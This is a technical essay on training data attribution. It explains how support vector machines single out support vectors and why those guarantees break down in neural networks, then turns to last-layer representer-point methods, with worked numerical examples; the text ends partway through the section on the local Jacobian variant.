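# Which Training Examples a Prediction Depends On, from Support Vector Machines to Neural Networks

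## What a support vector is

A machine-learning model learns its parameters from training examples, and any single prediction depends on some of those examples more than on others. Training data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's prediction on one input, called the query, back to the particular examples it depends on. For most models there is no settled way to do this, because "depends on" can mean several things, but for the support vector machine, an older kind of model, there is a nearly exact answer.

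A support vector machine is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. Vladimir Vapnik developed the linear version in the 1960s. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries, and Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended it to data that no boundary separates perfectly. In every version the prediction is a weighted sum with one term per training example, and usually most of the weights are zero. The examples with nonzero weights are the support vectors.

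### The boundary with the widest margin

Let each training example be a point xᵢ with a label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b

from a vector w and a number b, and predicts the class from the sign of the score. The points where the score is zero form the boundary: a single point if the inputs lie on a line, a line if they lie in a plane, a hyperplane in higher dimensions. If one boundary separates the two classes, infinitely many do, and they disagree about new inputs. The support vector machine uses the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That distance is the margin.

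A point x lies at distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest examples score exactly +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and a wide margin means a short w. This gives the hard-margin problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

There is one constraint per training example. The standard way to solve such a problem attaches a nonnegative number aᵢ, a multiplier, to each constraint. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, sets out the conditions that the solution must satisfy, known after their discoverers as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions:

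- w = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ
- Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0
- yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i
- aᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
- aᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1] = 0 for every i

The last condition, complementary slackness, produces the zeros. For each example, the product of the multiplier and the bracket must be zero, so at least one of them must be zero. If an example scores better than the constraint requires, the bracket is positive and the multiplier must be zero. Only an example exactly on the margin can have a positive multiplier. The multiplier is also the rate at which the minimum of ½‖w‖² would rise if the constraint on that example became stricter. If a constraint has room to spare, tightening it slightly doesn't change the minimum.

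Burges interprets the same equations mechanically, treating the boundary as a stiff sheet. Each support vector pushes on the sheet with force aᵢ, and the two classes push from opposite sides. The second condition makes the forces cancel, and the first makes the torques cancel.

Substituting the first two conditions back into the problem removes w and b and leaves the dual form, a problem in the multipliers alone:

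maximize Σᵢ aᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) subject to aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ = 0.

### Four examples on a line

Put two negative examples at −4 and −1 and two positive ones at 1 and 3. The nearest opposite pair is −1 and 1, so the boundary sits halfway between them at 0, and the requirement that these two score −1 and +1 gives w = 1 and b = 0. The examples at −4 and 3 score −4 and 3, well beyond what their constraints demand, so their multipliers are zero. The other two multipliers must be equal (second condition) and must add up to w = 1 (first condition), which makes each of them 0.5. The prediction formula is

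f(x) = 0.5·(+1)·(1·x) + 0.5·(−1)·(−1·x) = x.

Retraining on parts of this set gives the following.

| Training set | f(x) | Support vectors and multipliers | Score at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four examples | x | −1 and 1, each 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without 3 | x | −1 and 1, each 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without −4 and 3 | x | −1 and 1, each 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without 1 | 0.5x − 0.5 | −1 and 3, each 0.125 | −0.25 |
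| Without −1 | 0.4x + 0.6 | −4 and 1, each 0.08 | 0.8 |

Deleting the training point at 3 changes nothing, but deleting the one at 1 moves the boundary from 0 to 1 and flips the prediction for x = 0.5 from positive to negative.

In the table, the example at 3 has weight zero only because the example at 1 is present. If the example at 1 is removed, the example at 3 becomes the nearest positive example and gets a nonzero weight. An example's share of the sum also differs from the effect of removing it. At the query 0.5, the example at 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the score, but retraining without it lowers the score by 0.75.

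### Kernels and curved boundaries

A straight boundary often separates the classes poorly. We can instead compute a list of features φ(x) from each input, such as squares and products of its coordinates, and separate the classes linearly in the space of features. A flat boundary in that space can correspond to a curved boundary in the original input space.

Burges counts 183,181,376 features for images of 16 by 16 pixels when the features are all products of four pixel values. The dual form doesn't require computing them, because it uses the examples only through inner products. It needs only a function k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z), called a kernel, that gives the inner product directly. For inputs with two coordinates, the kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)² equals the inner product of the features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². For the images, computing the kernel (x·z)⁴ takes one inner product of two vectors of 256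 numbers and a fourth power. Another common kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), corresponds to infinitely many features and measures how similar two inputs are by how close together they are.

Replacing every inner product by k gives the prediction formula in its general form:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b.

A training example therefore affects a prediction through two numbers. Its multiplier aᵢ is the same for every query, while the similarity k(xᵢ, x) changes with the query. This means the model uses the same set of support vectors for every query, but how much each one contributes to the prediction varies.

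### Soft margins

If the classes overlap, no w and b satisfy all the constraints. Cortes and Vapnik let each example fall short of its constraint by an amount ξᵢ, at a price. In the most common version the problem becomes

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where the user chooses C, the cost of a unit of shortfall. The dual form stays the same except that each multiplier now has a ceiling: 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C. Examples that score beyond the margin still have multiplier zero. Those exactly on it can have any value in the range, and those that fall short of it, including all training examples on the wrong side of the boundary, have aᵢ = C.

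The number of support vectors thus depends partly on C. In the four-point example, any C of at least 0.5 gives the hard-margin solution. With C = 0.1, the solution is f(x) = (2x + 1)/7, and all four examples are support vectors. The multipliers for −1 and 1 are at the ceiling of 0.1, and those for −4 and 3 are about 0.012.

A large multiplier can be a sign of bad data. Boser and colleagues ranked the support vectors of a handwritten-digit classifier by multiplier, and some of the highest-ranked images were meaningless. After they removed the meaningless and ambiguous images from the training set, the error on test images fell.

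### The four properties

What makes support vectors attractive as an answer to the attribution question comes down to four properties, and any substitute for them in a neural network has to stand comparison with these:

1. The prediction is a weighted sum over training examples.
2. Most of the weights are zero.
3. Deleting one zero-weight example and retraining changes nothing.
4. Training on the nonzero-weight examples alone returns the same model.

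The first property is the least specific to support vector machines. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) proves it for a large family of methods. If the loss depends on the model only through its outputs on the training examples, and the added penalty strictly increases with ‖w‖, then every minimizer has the form f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢk(xᵢ, x), plus b if the model has an unpenalized constant. To prove this, we write w as the sum of a combination of the training features φ(xᵢ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has inner product zero with every φ(xᵢ), so it doesn't change the training outputs or the loss. If it is nonzero, it makes w longer and raises the penalty, so a minimizer has no perpendicular part. This argument doesn't make any of the weights cᵢ zero. The zeros come from the support vector machine's particular loss, and most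 other losses don't produce them.

How far the second property holds depends on the data. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, one per digit, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The number of support vectors ranged from 989 for the digit 1 to 2,765 for the digit 9, or between 1.6% and 4.6% of the training set. On a smaller set of 7,300 images from the US Postal Service, raising the degree of the polynomial kernel from 3 to 7 multiplied the number of features by about ten billion but increased the average number of support vectors only from 148 to 190. The proportion can be much higher on other problems. Burges mentions one with 110,000 training examples and 100,000 support vectors. Noisy labels alone can cause this, since every training example on the wrong side of the boundary is a support vector. Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, proved lower bounds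 on the number of support vectors as the training set grows.

The third and fourth properties are guarantees that follow from the KKT conditions. Suppose w, b and the multipliers solve the problem on the full training set, and we delete some or all of the examples whose multiplier is zero. This removes only zero terms from the sum that gives w and from Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ. The constraints on the remaining examples still hold, as does complementary slackness. The old solution therefore satisfies every KKT condition of the smaller problem.

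The support vector problem is convex, meaning roughly that its objective is bowl-shaped and its constraints leave a region without dents or holes. In a convex problem, any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is a global minimum. Since ½‖w‖² has only one lowest point on such a region, w is also unique, and any support vector exactly on the margin with a multiplier below C then fixes b. Retraining on the smaller set therefore gives the same solution. In a problem with many local minima, the old solution could still satisfy the KKT conditions on the smaller set, but retraining could end at a different solution.

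The argument also requires a fixed kernel, so that φ(xᵢ) is the same vector before and after the deletion. If the features were learned too, deleting one example could change the features of all the others, and the old sum for w would no longer describe the retrained model.

A small exception is that b is not always unique. Burges and Crisp (1999) showed in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that when the solution is not unique, all support vectors have multipliers at the upper limit C. This happens in the four-point example at C = 0.01, where w is 0.09 and every b between −0.64 and 0.73 is equally good. Whether you get the same model then depends on how the software chooses b.

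A more serious limit is that deleting an example with a nonzero weight may not change the model, even though deleting one with a zero weight is guaranteed not to. Burges gives four points at the corners of a square, positive at (1, 1) and (1, −1), negative at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The boundary is the vertical line through the middle. Weights of 0.25 on all four corners produce it, and so do weights of 0.5 on the two upper corners and zero on the lower ones, so the same model can have different lists of support vectors. Deleting any one corner leaves the boundary where it was, whatever weight that corner had. Cortes and Vapnik note the same non-uniqueness, and they use "support vector" more broadly, for every example exactly on the margin, which here includes all four corners whatever their weights.

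### From counting support vectors to bounding the error

The third property also gives an estimate of how well the machine will do on new data. Leave out one training example, retrain on the rest, test on the example left out, and repeat for every example in turn. The fraction of mistakes is the leave-one-out error. In the separable case, leaving out an example that is not a support vector returns the same classifier, which already had that example right. Only support vectors can become mistakes, so with n + 1 examples

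leave-one-out error ≤ (number of support vectors)/(n + 1).

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Generalization error of SVM* explain that this also applies to unseen data. If all examples come independently from the same source, the left-out example is no different from a new one, so on average the leave-one-out error over n + 1 examples equals the test error of a machine trained on n. The expected test error is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n + 1. Kowalczyk's *Sparsity of data representation of optimal kernel machine and leave-one-out estimator* extended the result to soft margins and a broad class of other kernel methods.

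For the four points on a line, the bound is 2/4. Leaving out −1 makes the classifier get that point wrong, and leaving out 1 puts that point exactly on the new boundary. On real data the bound tends to be loose. For the digit 9 in Cortes and Vapnik's experiment, the bound is 4.6%, while the classifier got 63 of 10,000 test images wrong, or 0.63%.

Burges wrote, "I have yet to find a use for this bound". In many cases he saw the error rise while the number of support vectors fell. When he tried to use the bound to choose the width σ of a kernel on digit images, it had no minimum in the range he tested, while a much looser bound of another kind had one in the right place. The bound is weak because it assumes the worst case, that every support vector becomes a mistake when left out, which is false for the corners of the square. Vapnik and Chapelle (2000), in *Bounds on Error Expectation for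 Support Vector Machines*, replaced the count with a geometric quantity, the span of the support vectors, and found that it predicted test error very accurately.

The count has held up better in theory. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, study what they call stable compression schemes: procedures that pick a few training examples, rebuild from them a classifier that labels the whole training set correctly, and would pick the same few if any unpicked example were missing. This is the deletion property stated for learning methods in general. For separable data in d dimensions the support vector machine is such a scheme with at most d + 1 picked examples, however large the training set. (Where the multipliers are not unique, as in the square, the scheme picks one sufficient subset.) The bound on the average error dates from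 1966, but a bound of the best possible order that holds with high probability had been an open problem since Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised it in 1974. Bousquet and colleagues proved it: with m examples and at most ℓ of them picked, the error stays below

2(ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ))/(m − 2ℓ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten dimensions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.37%.

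## Why neural networks have no ready-made support vectors

The four properties depend on particular aspects of the support vector machine. A kernel machine loses some of them if we change the loss or add enough features. Neural networks also learn their features, and their training can end at many different solutions.

### The flat part of the loss

Write m = y·f(x) for an example's score times its label. If the model classifies the example correctly, m is positive, and the larger it is, the more comfortable the classification. The soft-margin machine minimizes

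½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ), with ℓ(m) = max(0, 1 − m).

This ℓ is the hinge loss, and it equals the shortfall ξ from the soft-margin problem. Many other kernel classifiers minimize the same expression with a different ℓ. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ), with aᵢ = −C·ℓ′(mᵢ).

An example's weight is C times the downward slope of the loss at its score. The hinge loss falls at a constant rate until a kink at m = 1 and is flat after that. Soft-margin multipliers are therefore C for examples below the margin, zero for those beyond it, and anywhere from zero to C for those exactly on it. *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) derives the same rule for a family of losses with such a kink.

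The downward slope −ℓ′(m) for four common losses is as follows.

| Loss | ℓ(m) | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.0067 |

The squared loss is flat only at m = 1, and it gives negative weights to examples with m above 1. The logistic loss is not flat anywhere. Fitting the four points from the earlier example (−4, −1, 1 and 3) with the logistic loss, C = 1 and no constant b gives w = 0.89, with weights of about 0.03, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.06. Deleting the point at 3 lowers w to 0.79, whereas with the hinge loss it changed nothing.

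In *Sparse Least Squares Support Vector Machine Classifiers*, Suykens, Lukas and Vandewalle describe the lack of sparseness as a drawback of the squared loss and propose a way to impose sparseness after training. The usual procedure is to drop the examples with the smallest weights, retrain on the rest and repeat. This shortens the list of examples the model depends on, but each round changes the model a little because the dropped weights were small but not zero.

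The share of training examples that are support vectors in a large training set also depends on the loss. Steinwart calculated the limit of this share for the Gaussian kernel, with a penalty that weakens slowly as the training set grows. For the hinge loss, the limit is twice the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. For the squared hinge loss, it is the probability that an input's label is uncertain at all, and for the squared loss it is 1. If random errors flip 10% of the labels, regardless of the input, the three limits are 20%, 100% and 100%.

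The factor of two comes from the hinge loss. If the multipliers are scaled so that none exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of examples, their sum tends to the lowest achievable average hinge loss. The best classifier outputs +1 or −1, so its hinge loss is 2 on each mistake and 0 elsewhere, which averages to twice the error rate. Since each multiplier is at most 1/n, at least that share of the examples must have nonzero multipliers. Under Steinwart's conditions, few examples lie exactly on the margin, so nearly all the nonzero multipliers equal 1/n and the share is no larger than twice the error rate.

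Sparsity also limits which class probabilities we can recover from a model's score. Bartlett and Tewari proved that if a loss lets us recover these probabilities, then in the limit every example whose probability lies in the recoverable range becomes a support vector. With a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge, that range is from 1/4 to 3/4. With the plain hinge loss, we can't recover probabilities in any range. This matters for neural networks because people usually train them to output probabilities.

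A model can also get zero weights without a flat loss. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, keeps the weighted sum of kernels, one per training example, but treats each weight as uncertain, with a bell-shaped prior distribution centred on zero. Each prior has its own width, and the algorithm adjusts the widths to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice, many widths shrink to zero, which fixes the corresponding weights at zero. Tipping reports accuracy comparable to a support vector machine's with far fewer kernel terms.

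But the remaining examples, the relevance vectors, don't have the deletion properties. The fit uses a matrix with one row per training example and one column per kernel term. Setting an example's weight to zero removes its column but not its row, so its label still helps determine the other weights. Deleting the example also removes the row, which can change the model. A relevance vector machine's predictions may therefore still depend on examples that don't appear in its sparse prediction formula.

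### When every example is a support vector

Even with the hinge loss, the zeros can disappear if there are enough features. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, showed that in sufficiently high dimension all training examples usually become support vectors. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, then found an exact condition for hard-margin machines without a constant b. Leave out one example and find the shortest w that gives each of the others a score of exactly +1 or −1, matching its label. If the left-out example then has m below 1, and the same is true for every other choice of left-out example, all of them are support vectors. (The condition assumes that the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent.)

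The reason is easiest to see with random features. Suppose each of d features is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. Each example has a squared length of about d, while its inner product with any other example is typically about √d in size. The examples are almost perpendicular, so fitting the others gives the left-out example a random score near zero, with a typical size of √(n/d). The largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size, so it stays below 1 if d exceeds 2n ln n.

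Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that this is the true threshold. When the number of examples n is large, the probability that all of them are support vectors jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the number of features d passes about 2n ln n. For 1,000 examples, that is about 13,800 features. They also simulated six feature distributions, with 400 trials per setting, and saw the jump in the same place for all six. Most examples become support vectors with far fewer features. According to a formula by Buhot and Gordon that Hsu and colleagues quote, about 97% are support vectors when there are five times as many features as examples.

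The number of features alone does not determine how many examples become support vectors. Hsu and colleagues show two machines that fit the same kind of curve to 32 examples with 32,769 sine and cosine features. In one, all 32 examples are support vectors, and in the other only 18 are. The machines differ in how quickly their features shrink as frequency rises. If λⱼ is the variance of feature j, the effective dimension (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ² equals the number of features when all variances are equal, and is close to 1 when one feature dominates. Hsu and colleagues calculated analogous quantities of about 108 for the first machine and 3.2 for the second.

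Muthukumar and colleagues proved that a classifier can generalize well even when every training example is a support vector, although the bound based on counting support vectors is then useless. When all examples are on the margin, the support vector machine's w is also the shortest w that fits the labels exactly. Kaushik, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs*, extend this result to general kernels. They point out that training with the squared loss leads to this exact fit and training with the logistic loss leads to the support vector machine, so the equivalence helps explain why the two losses often perform similarly.

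For attribution, we still have a weighted sum over training examples, but it is no longer sparse. The guarantees about deleting zero-weight examples remain true, but they don't help here because no example has zero weight. We could still rank examples by their contributions to a prediction.

### Two examples and three answers

A ranking by contribution would not settle which examples a prediction depends on, even in a machine small enough to solve by hand. Take a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −0.5, with C = 0.8 and no constant b, so that f(x) = wx. The machine minimizes

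½w² + 0.8·max(0, 1 − w) + 0.8·max(0, 1 − 0.5w).

Below w = 1, both examples fall short of the margin, and the slope of this expression is w − 0.8 − 0.4, which is negative. Between 1 and 2, only the negative example falls short, and the slope is w − 0.4, which is positive. The minimum is therefore at w = 1. The negative example has m = 0.5, so its multiplier is at the ceiling of 0.8. The positive example is exactly on the margin, and its multiplier is 0.6 because a₁ + 0.5a₂ must equal 1.

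| | Example at 1 | Example at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to w | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fall in w after deletion and retraining | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Derivative of w with respect to the example's weight in the loss | 0 | 0 |

At the query x = 1, the score is w, so the last three rows also describe the prediction there, though each measures something different.

Each example contributes the product of its multiplier, label and input to the prediction. The negative example has the larger multiplier but contributes less because its input is closer to zero.

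An example's removal effect is the change in a prediction after retraining without that example. If we delete the positive example, the negative example's multiplier stays at its ceiling and w falls to 0.4, a drop equal to the positive example's contribution of 0.6. If we delete the negative example, we lose its contribution of 0.4, but the positive example's multiplier rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so w falls by only 0.2.

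Slightly reweighting either example leaves w unchanged. If we multiply the positive example's loss by a factor s and leave the other loss alone, w stays at 1 as long as s is at least 0.75. If we reweight the negative example instead, w stays at 1 for any s between 0.5 and 2.5. This happens because the positive example sits at the kink in its loss, and its Lagrange multiplier adjusts to cancel the change. An example's influence is the derivative of w with respect to s at s = 1, which is zero for both examples.

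The last two answers are connected because deleting an example means lowering its s from 1 to 0. As s falls for the negative example, w stays constant until s = 0.5, then falls at a rate of 0.4 per unit of s, for a total removal effect of 0.2. The derivative at s = 1 is zero, so it can't be used to predict this effect.

With C = 0.5, the solution is w = 0.75, both examples fall short of the margin, and both multipliers are at their upper limit, C. The contribution, removal effect and derivative are all 0.5 for the positive example and 0.25 for the negative one. These three answers differ at C = 0.8 because an example on the margin can offset changes in the others.

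*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) replaces the last layer of a neural network with a support vector machine and attributes predictions to training examples by their contributions. It states a theorem that an example's contribution equals the effect of slightly reweighting that example, unless the example lies exactly on the margin. The negative example above is a counterexample, because it is off the margin and contributes 0.4 but has a derivative of zero. The proof uses only the curvature of the penalty ½‖w‖² and leaves out the kinks in the losses of other examples. The equality holds if no training example lies on the margin, but a support vector machine usually has some that do.

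### Training a neural network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, such as max(0, z). The weights and any constants added to the sums are the network's parameters, written θ. A small network has thousands of parameters, and a large language model has billions or more.

Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the total loss L(θ) on the training examples. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the logistic loss when there are two classes. This loss has no flat part, so every example has some effect on the parameters, and the second property, that most weights are zero, no longer holds. An example with m = 10 still has a slope of about 0.00005. If we treat slopes that small as negligible, the list of relevant examples depends on the cutoff.

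The standard search method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Starting from random parameters, the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. By the chain rule, one such step changes the output on a query x by approximately

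η Σᵢ (−ℓ′(mᵢ)) yᵢ K(xᵢ, x), with K(xᵢ, x) = ∇f(xᵢ; θ)·∇f(x; θ).

The function K is the gradient kernel, also called the neural tangent kernel. It compares how the outputs at the two inputs respond to changes in the parameters. K is positive when adjusting the parameters to raise the output on a training example also raises the output on the query.

A single step thus has the same form as a support vector machine's prediction formula, with a slope, a label and a similarity for each example. For a linear model f(x) = w·φ(x), the gradient with respect to w is φ(x), so K is the ordinary kernel and stays the same throughout training. In a neural network, K depends on the current parameters, so it changes during training.

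The network f(x) = v·max(0, ux) has two parameters, u and v. If u is positive, the gradient at a positive input x is (vx, ux), and the gradient kernel of two positive inputs x and z is (u² + v²)xz. If training starts at u = v = 0.5 and uses the squared loss on one example, x = 1 with label 1, it ends at u = v = 1, and the kernel's similarity between inputs 1 and 2 rises from 1 to 4. If u starts negative, the output and its gradient are zero at every positive input, so the example cannot change the parameters.

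In larger networks, training changes which inputs count as similar because the early layers learn features, such as edges and textures in images, that depend on all the training data. As a result, the first property no longer holds in the form it takes for support vector machines, a weighted sum with a fixed kernel and the same weights for every query. The change in similarity also undermines both deletion properties, which require a fixed kernel. Extremely wide networks with a suitable scaling are an exception, since their gradient kernel hardly changes during training and they behave like ordinary kernel machines.

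One way to recover a fixed kernel is to split the network into a feature extractor and a last layer, as Yolcu and colleagues do. If we freeze the feature extractor, the last layer is a linear model on fixed features, so the theory of kernel machines applies to it. But retraining the whole network without an example would also change the features.

### Many solutions for the same data

The deletion properties also require the training problem to have a single solution. The loss of a neural network typically has many minima, which can fit the training examples equally well but give different predictions for new inputs. An example whose loss has zero slope at the end of training may still have affected which of these minima the algorithm reached.

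This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on two positive examples, A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1), using the hinge loss with no penalty on the length of w. Any w with w₁ ≥ 1 and w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent with very small steps stops at the first such w it reaches, so the final w depends on how training goes.

| Starting w | Order of examples | Final w | Score at (0, 1) | Same score after retraining without B |
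|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A and B together | (1, 1/3) | 1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | A until its loss is zero, then B | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | B until its loss is zero, then A | (1, 1/2) | 1/2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | Any | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, A and B both move w until B's loss reaches zero at (2/3, 1/3), and then A alone moves w to (1, 1/3). B then has a score of 4/3, on the flat part of the loss, so its weight would be zero if we computed it from the final slope. Yet retraining without B lowers the score at (0, 1) from 1/3 to 0. The old solution still has zero loss on the smaller training set, but training no longer reaches it. A hard-margin support vector machine without a constant term would return the shortest solution, (1, 0), whatever the starting point or the order of the examples.

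So when there are many minima, a zero weight at the end of training doesn't guarantee that deleting the example is harmless (the third property), and the examples with nonzero weights don't determine the model (the fourth). The table also shows that the training set alone doesn't determine the effect of removing an example. Deleting B lowers the score by 1/3, 0, 1/2 or 0, depending on the start and the order.

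Neural networks have both sources of variation. Their initial parameters are random, and so is the order of the data, because each gradient step normally uses a small random batch of examples. Two runs on the same training set usually produce different models, so the fourth property fails even before we delete an example. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable in principle, but deleting one example can change every later batch. Comparing one run with the example to one run without it therefore mixes the effect of the example with chance, which is why removal experiments average over many runs.

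## Weighted sums over training examples from the last layer

Several attribution methods freeze every layer of a network except the last, which leaves a linear model on fixed features. They then write the prediction as a weighted sum over training examples.

### Representer points

Let φ(x) be the vector of numbers that enters the last layer for an input x, and let wⱼ be the last layer's weights for class j. The network's score for class j is fⱼ(x) = wⱼ·φ(x). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pⱼ(x) by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

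Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, add a penalty on the length of the last layer's weights, so that training minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖².

Here Lᵢ is the loss on training example i, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to wⱼ is zero. Since wⱼ affects Lᵢ only through the score fⱼ(xᵢ), the chain rule gives

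(1/n) Σᵢ (∂Lᵢ/∂fⱼ(xᵢ)) φ(xᵢ) + 2λwⱼ = 0.

We solve this for wⱼ and take the inner product with φ(x):

fⱼ(x) = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), with cᵢⱼ = −(1/2λn) ∂Lᵢ/∂fⱼ(xᵢ).

This is the previous section's rule, that an example's weight is proportional to the downward slope of its loss, applied to a network's features. The derivation requires only that the derivative with respect to the last layer be zero, so the rule holds for any features and at any local minimum, not just the best one.

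For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose an image has the label "cat" and the network gives it probabilities of 0.9 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for horse. The image's weights, up to the factor 1/(2λn), are +0.1 for cat, −0.08 for dog and −0.02 for horse. The image raises the cat score of similar queries and lowers their dog and horse scores by the same total amount.

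Softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so none of these weights is exactly zero, and every training example appears in the sum for every class. Only the first of the four properties holds here. The weights still differ greatly in size. An example that the network classifies with 99.9% confidence has a hundredth of the weight of one it classifies with 90% confidence.

The negative terms can be informative. Yeh and colleagues studied a classifier of animal photographs that misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score the most. Each of the four showed an antelope next to another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal. The network had apparently learned from them to ignore small antelopes. This is a useful finding, though it is a little suspicious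 that 12 different queries led to the same four images.

### Refitting the last layer

We usually can't apply the formula to a trained network as is. If training had no penalty on the last layer's weights, the zero-derivative condition doesn't contain wⱼ as a separate term, so we can't solve for it. With cross-entropy and features that separate the classes, the loss has no minimum, because scaling up the weights always lowers it further.

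Even with a penalty, training normally stops before the derivative reaches zero. If the derivative of the whole objective with respect to wⱼ is still gⱼ, the sum over training examples differs from wⱼ by gⱼ/(2λ). With λ = 0.001, this difference is 500 times the remaining derivative.

Yeh and colleagues therefore freeze the features and fit the last layer again, this time to high precision. To explain an existing network, they fit the new last layer to that network's probabilities instead of the labels, so that the new model behaves like the old one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the refitted model's probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with those from the weighted sum. Refitting took about 7 seconds. Scoring all training images for one query then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for the influence-function code they tested.

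Fitting to the old probabilities changes what the weights mean. If qᵢⱼ is the old network's probability for class j on example i, and pᵢⱼ is the refitted one, the weight becomes

cᵢⱼ = (qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)/(2λn).

The label no longer appears in an example's weight. The weight is now large if the penalty has pulled the refitted model away from the old network on that example. The weighted sum is still a valid decomposition of the refitted model's output, but its terms are harder to interpret as "what the network learned from this example".

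The weights on the training examples are also not unique. Suppose a network has 2,048 features and 50,000 training images. Each wⱼ is then a list of 2,048 numbers, and at least 47,952 independent changes to the 50,000 weights, one per image, leave it the same. In *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove that, for kernels in general, the corresponding changes to the weights don't affect the function at any input. They prefer the weights that come from the loss derivative because these measure how sensitive the loss is to each output. This preference is reasonable, but the model's predictions alone don't determine which weights to use, as in the example of the four corners of the square.

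### The local Jacobian variant

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found two practical faults in representer points. First, the ranking of training examples depends on λ. For one CIFAR-10 test image, none of the top three training images at λ = 0.00001 was in the top three at 0.0001, 0.01 or 0.1. Second, the ranking hardly depends on the test image. With λ fixed, four test images that the network put in the same class had the same top three training images in the same order.

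The second fault arises because the query enters the score only through φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), and a well-trained network gives images of one class similar features. Suppose one training image has weight 0.5 and another 0.01, and their similarities to queries of the class all lie between 0.7 and 1. The first then contributes at least 0.35 and the second at most 0.01 for every query of the class.

Their alternative avoids the penalty. It starts from the trained last layer w, which it assumes to be close to a point where the average loss has zero derivative, and takes one small step uphill to a nearby w*. For a network with one output, approximating the derivative by a straight line between the two points gives

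w ≈ w* − (1/n) Σᵢ H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(w*),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by φ(x) gives

f(x) ≈ w*·φ(x) − (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ φ(xᵢ)·H⁻¹φ(x),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to its score. Sui and colleagues divide the term w*·φ(x) equally among the n training examples, so that the contributions add up to the whole prediction.

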